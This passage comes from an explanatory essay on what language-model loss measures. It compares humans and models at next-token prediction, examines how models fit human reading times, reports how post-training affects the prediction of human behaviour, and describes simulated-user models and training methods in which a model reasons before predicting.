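For example, if there were only three tokens and a person thought the two wrong ones were half and a quarter as likely as the right one, the right one would have a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers estimated the full sum from the small sample of tokens that GPT-2 generated, correcting for how often GPT-2 would produce each one. They also scored the game so that participants would do best by ignoring where the wrong token came from.

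People did worse than the models on this measure too. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that even relatively small models, such as GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, predict tokens better than people.

The experiment does not give a reliable figure for human perplexity. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand, and the lowest available answer was 1%, even for a token that was obviously wrong. If someone gave that answer for all 50,000 wrong tokens, the ratios would add up to about 505, and the person's estimated probability for the right token would be 0.2%. Most of the sampled tokens were plausible, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The accuracy experiment is better evidence because it doesn't require people to state probabilities.

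An earlier, much lower estimate of human perplexity, 12, made people look better than GPT-3, which scored 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject that estimate because it came from fitting a curve to people's ratings of sentences written by much weaker models, then extending the curve far beyond the data.

### Why people lose, and what that says about loss

People are worse than language models at next-token prediction partly because their knowledge is narrower. Knowing a little about an enormous number of subjects helps in predicting random web pages, and no person has read as much as even a small language model.

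Lack of practice could be another reason, but the seven most practised people did no better than average. Five hours of practice is very little compared with a model's training, so their results show only that people do not improve quickly.

The task is also unnatural, because tokens are sometimes fragments of words and participants had not studied how the tokenizer splits text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. But that restriction also removed many rare names, which models may be especially good at predicting.

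A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each possible continuation is. This is why people could write more coherently than GPT-2 and still be worse at predicting the next token.

The result refutes Mahoney's equivalence. GPT-2 gave a useless answer to the message about the bear attack, yet it is among the models that predict web text better than people do. So a loss below the human level is not evidence of human-level ability in general. Among language models, lower loss tends to go with higher benchmark scores because both improve with size and training. People acquire their abilities in other ways, so there is no reason to expect their loss and scores to follow the same relationship.

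Yudkowsky was right that models can become better than people at predicting human-written text. But models reached that point while still far behind them at most of what people use language for.

### Better predictors and human readers

A model that predicts text better than people do may be a worse model of how people read. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists estimate how long readers will spend on each word from how improbable a language model rates it. They first predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, then add the model's ratings and measure how much the predictions improve.

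In early studies, models with lower loss matched reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that this relationship reversed in studies from around 2022 onwards, which used more powerful models. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families against reading times from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and from ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model matched the reading times best and larger ones did worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found a similar reversal during training. Most models matched readers best after about two billion tokens, a tiny fraction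 of what current models are trained on.

Oh and Linzen blame the models' superhuman memory. A large model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which a human reader may not know. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. This explanation fits Oh and Schuler's 2022 finding that the larger the model, the more it underestimated the time people spend reading names.

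Oh and Linzen also point to short-term memory, since a language model can recall the exact wording of a passage from many pages earlier and people cannot. The evidence for this part of the explanation is mixed. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that giving transformers a memory that fades, as people's does, made them worse at predicting reading times.

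A different explanation is that readers' eyes respond mainly to simple word statistics. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared the predictions of three families of models with the frequencies of word pairs. The more closely a model's predictions followed those frequencies, the better they matched the time people spent on a word when they first reached it, with a correlation of about 0.97 or higher across saved copies of the models in each family. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so they must often plan the next eye movement before they have fully understood the previous word.

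Language models that are better at next-token prediction also match people's predictions more closely when people have time to think. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with one word. Larger models generally matched people's answers more closely, but the highest correlation was only 0.49. When three-quarters of people gave the same word, the model typically gave that word a probability of only about 25%.

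A large model also seems to contain a more human-like predictor. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) read predictions from the middle layers of networks by skipping the layers that follow. When people read stories by pressing a key to advance, predictions from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit to their reading times about three times as much as those from the last fifth. The last layers did best in a slower task, in which people chose which of two words continued the same stories. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each network, large models matched people at least as well as small ones did.

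These studies concern readers, who do not know what comes next, but the models learned to predict the words of writers, who often do. Learning where Elvis was born helps a model predict the text of his biography, but makes its predictions less like those of someone reading it. The model might still be able to estimate what a reader knows, but the probability it assigns to the next word does not measure that ability.

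### Predicting people before and after post-training

Post-training makes a model more useful, and it also changes how well the model predicts people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured this change with Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiment transcripts containing 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. The researchers measured each model's loss on participants' responses, given the instructions and all their earlier answers.

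In one study, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than post-trained versions of the same models in almost every comparison. The study measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference in loss divided by the typical spread of the losses. The average was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three are below 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect.

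The effect has also grown in Qwen models trained to follow instructions, from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people.

Post-training made the models less random, but it also changed which choices they assigned the highest probability. Reduced randomness would be the simplest explanation for their higher loss, because it can raise loss without changing a model's top prediction. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A base model that gives A a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.88 bits. If post-training raises that probability to 99%, the loss rises to 2.0 bits, although the top prediction is still A and still right 70% of the time. Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring accuracy on experiments with fixed choices. If reduced randomness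 were the only cause, accuracy should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell.

In the same study, giving the models facts about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality and clinical diagnoses, hardly changed the loss, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. A few general facts like these seem to add very little to predictions about a particular person once a model has that person's earlier answers in the same experiment.

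### What people do and what they ought to do

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. Developers train assistants on answers that human judges approve of. Judges tend to approve of cooperation and fairness, but people also bluff, hold grudges and retaliate.

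To test this, they compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value every round. The researchers gave each model the game so far and compared the probabilities it assigned to "accept" and "reject" with what the person did. For each pair, they recorded which model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions, leaving out pairs that predicted too poorly to compare.

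They then ran the same comparison on games with only one round and on choices between two lotteries:

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. They still won by about 5 to 1 when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so prompt format does not explain their lead. But post-trained models won clearly on one-round games and lotteries.

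The result also reversed within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and lost 32. From the second round on, they won 4 and lost 82. If these models had simply got worse at understanding games, they should have lost in the first round too.

In one-round games, people's choices are fairly close to what game theory recommends. The correlation with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, was 0.62 for people's choices, 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions. Shifting predictions towards the equilibrium therefore makes them more accurate in these games, but less accurate once players have a history with each other, because someone whose opponent has just cheated them may not make the recommended choice.

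This is good evidence about when post-training hurts prediction, but weaker evidence about why. Shapira and colleagues note that one-round games also appear in many textbooks, so post-training may have reinforced familiar answers rather than moral ones. An experiment that rewarded models for different kinds of answers could separate these two explanations.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made prediction worse in every area they tested, including risky choices, which seems to conflict with the lottery result. The difference may arise because Psych-201 transcripts show a model all of a person's earlier choices, so most of its predictions resemble the later rounds of a game more than a single lottery. The two studies also used different measures, loss and correlation.

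The effect of post-training on how well a model predicts people depends on what the training rewards, and neither study shows that post-training has to make models worse at this. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices, predicted choices better than its base model did, even in experiments unlike those it was trained on.

### Models trained to write like users

Developers often test assistants on simulated users, usually played by another assistant. Real users make typos, leave out details and change their minds, while assistants write complete, polished requests. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes an alternative, UserLM, made by training Llama base models on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT.

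The table gives perplexity on real users' messages from a separate collection of conversations. Each model had received a general description of what the user wanted.

| Model with 8 billion parameters | Perplexity on users' messages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 base model | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 assistant | 36.3 |
| UserLM | 7.4 |

Unlike in the psychology experiments, the base model did slightly worse than the assistant here, possibly because base models have less practice with the chat format. After training on users' messages, however, models that started as base models predicted users better than those that started as assistants.

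More capable assistants were not reliably better at playing users. In one test, models played a user who asked a quiz question without knowing the answer, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in role only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94% for UserLM.

How able an assistant appears also depends on which model simulates the user. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM models GPT-4o's users better than GPT-4o does, although it is a much weaker system in most respects.

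### Thinking before predicting

Standard scoring also leaves out much of what current systems do to solve problems. To measure loss, an evaluator supplies the true text and records the probability the model immediately gives each token. A reasoning model might write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, but the scored text does not contain that working.

Suppose a document states a hard problem and then gives the answer as a single token. A model might give that token a probability of 5% immediately and 90% after working through the problem, which would reduce its loss on the token by 4.2 bits. At the Chinchilla model's loss of about 2.7 bits per token, this reduction is less than 0.2% of the total loss on a 1,000-token document. But someone who needs the answer would usually get it from the model after the working, and would almost never get it otherwise.

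Some researchers have tried to bring thinking into prediction itself. *RLP* (2025) describes a training method in which a model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is the improvement that the thought brings:

reward = log *P*(next token | text, thought) − log *P*(next token | text)

The value of reasoning can be measured in the same units as loss. For example, a thought that raises the probability of the true token from 5% to 40% reduces the loss on that token by 3 bits.

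Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a simpler reward. Their model thought at length and then named the next token, earning 1 point if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. They trained a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, leaving out tokens that were easy to predict. The table shows top-1 accuracy on new texts of the same kind, at three levels of difficulty:

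| How the model predicted | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, before the new training | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| After thinking, before the new training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After thinking, after the new training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before the new training, the model predicted much worse when it thought first, although it could solve 51.2% of a set of difficult reasoning problems. It had learned to work out answers, which is a different skill from predicting how someone else will word a solution. After the training, its predictions were modestly more accurate with thinking than without. These results cover only accuracy on mathematics texts, so they do not show how much thinking would lower the loss on ordinary writing.

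Ordinary prediction training on the same texts cut the model's score on the reasoning problems from 51.2% to 10.7%, while training it to think before each token raised the score to 56.3%. Published solutions leave out most of the false starts and checking that a reasoning model relies on, so a model that learns to imitate these solutions may stop doing that work. Dong and colleagues used a small set of texts, and a larger, more varied set might do less damage.

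The value of thinking is clearest on a task that is hard to do in one step. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers to determine whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Next-token training followed by rewards for correct final answers worked better than next-token training alone. The models' answers also became longer during the reward training, as one would expect if they were learning to work through the string in steps.

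### Measuring systems that do real work

For AI systems that act, the results of their actions matter more than the words they produce. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'.

Loss could not replace a test of whether an agent can do a professional's job. Two designers can produce equally good work for the same client, and the two designs may have almost nothing in common, so the probability a model assigns to one professional's exact version is little evidence of whether the agent can do the job. An agent may also search the web, run a program and correct its mistakes, and none of this appears in the finished product.

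Outsiders usually can't measure a comparable loss for the leading systems. Shapira and colleagues tested only models with public weights because developers of closed systems do not make the base versions available. Even some developers who publish weights do not release their base models, so Binz and colleagues could not test the largest models in the latest Qwen generations. Token probabilities from the finished assistant are not a substitute, because post-training has changed them.

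### Systems for which loss is still useful

Loss remains a useful guide to the ability of base models, especially when they have similar training data and the evaluator scores them on the same new text. The loss of an assistant's base model gives some indication of the model's ability before post-training, but two developers could turn equally good base models into assistants of very different ability. A test of finished work is far more informative than loss for an agent that thinks at length and uses tools.

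Predicting people is the one job for which loss is the right measure whatever the system. Someone who wants to simulate patients, voters or users needs accurate probabilities for what those people will say or do, and loss on their real responses measures that accuracy. The best system for this job may be a base model or a small specialist model like UserLM, even if a leading assistant is better at almost everything else.
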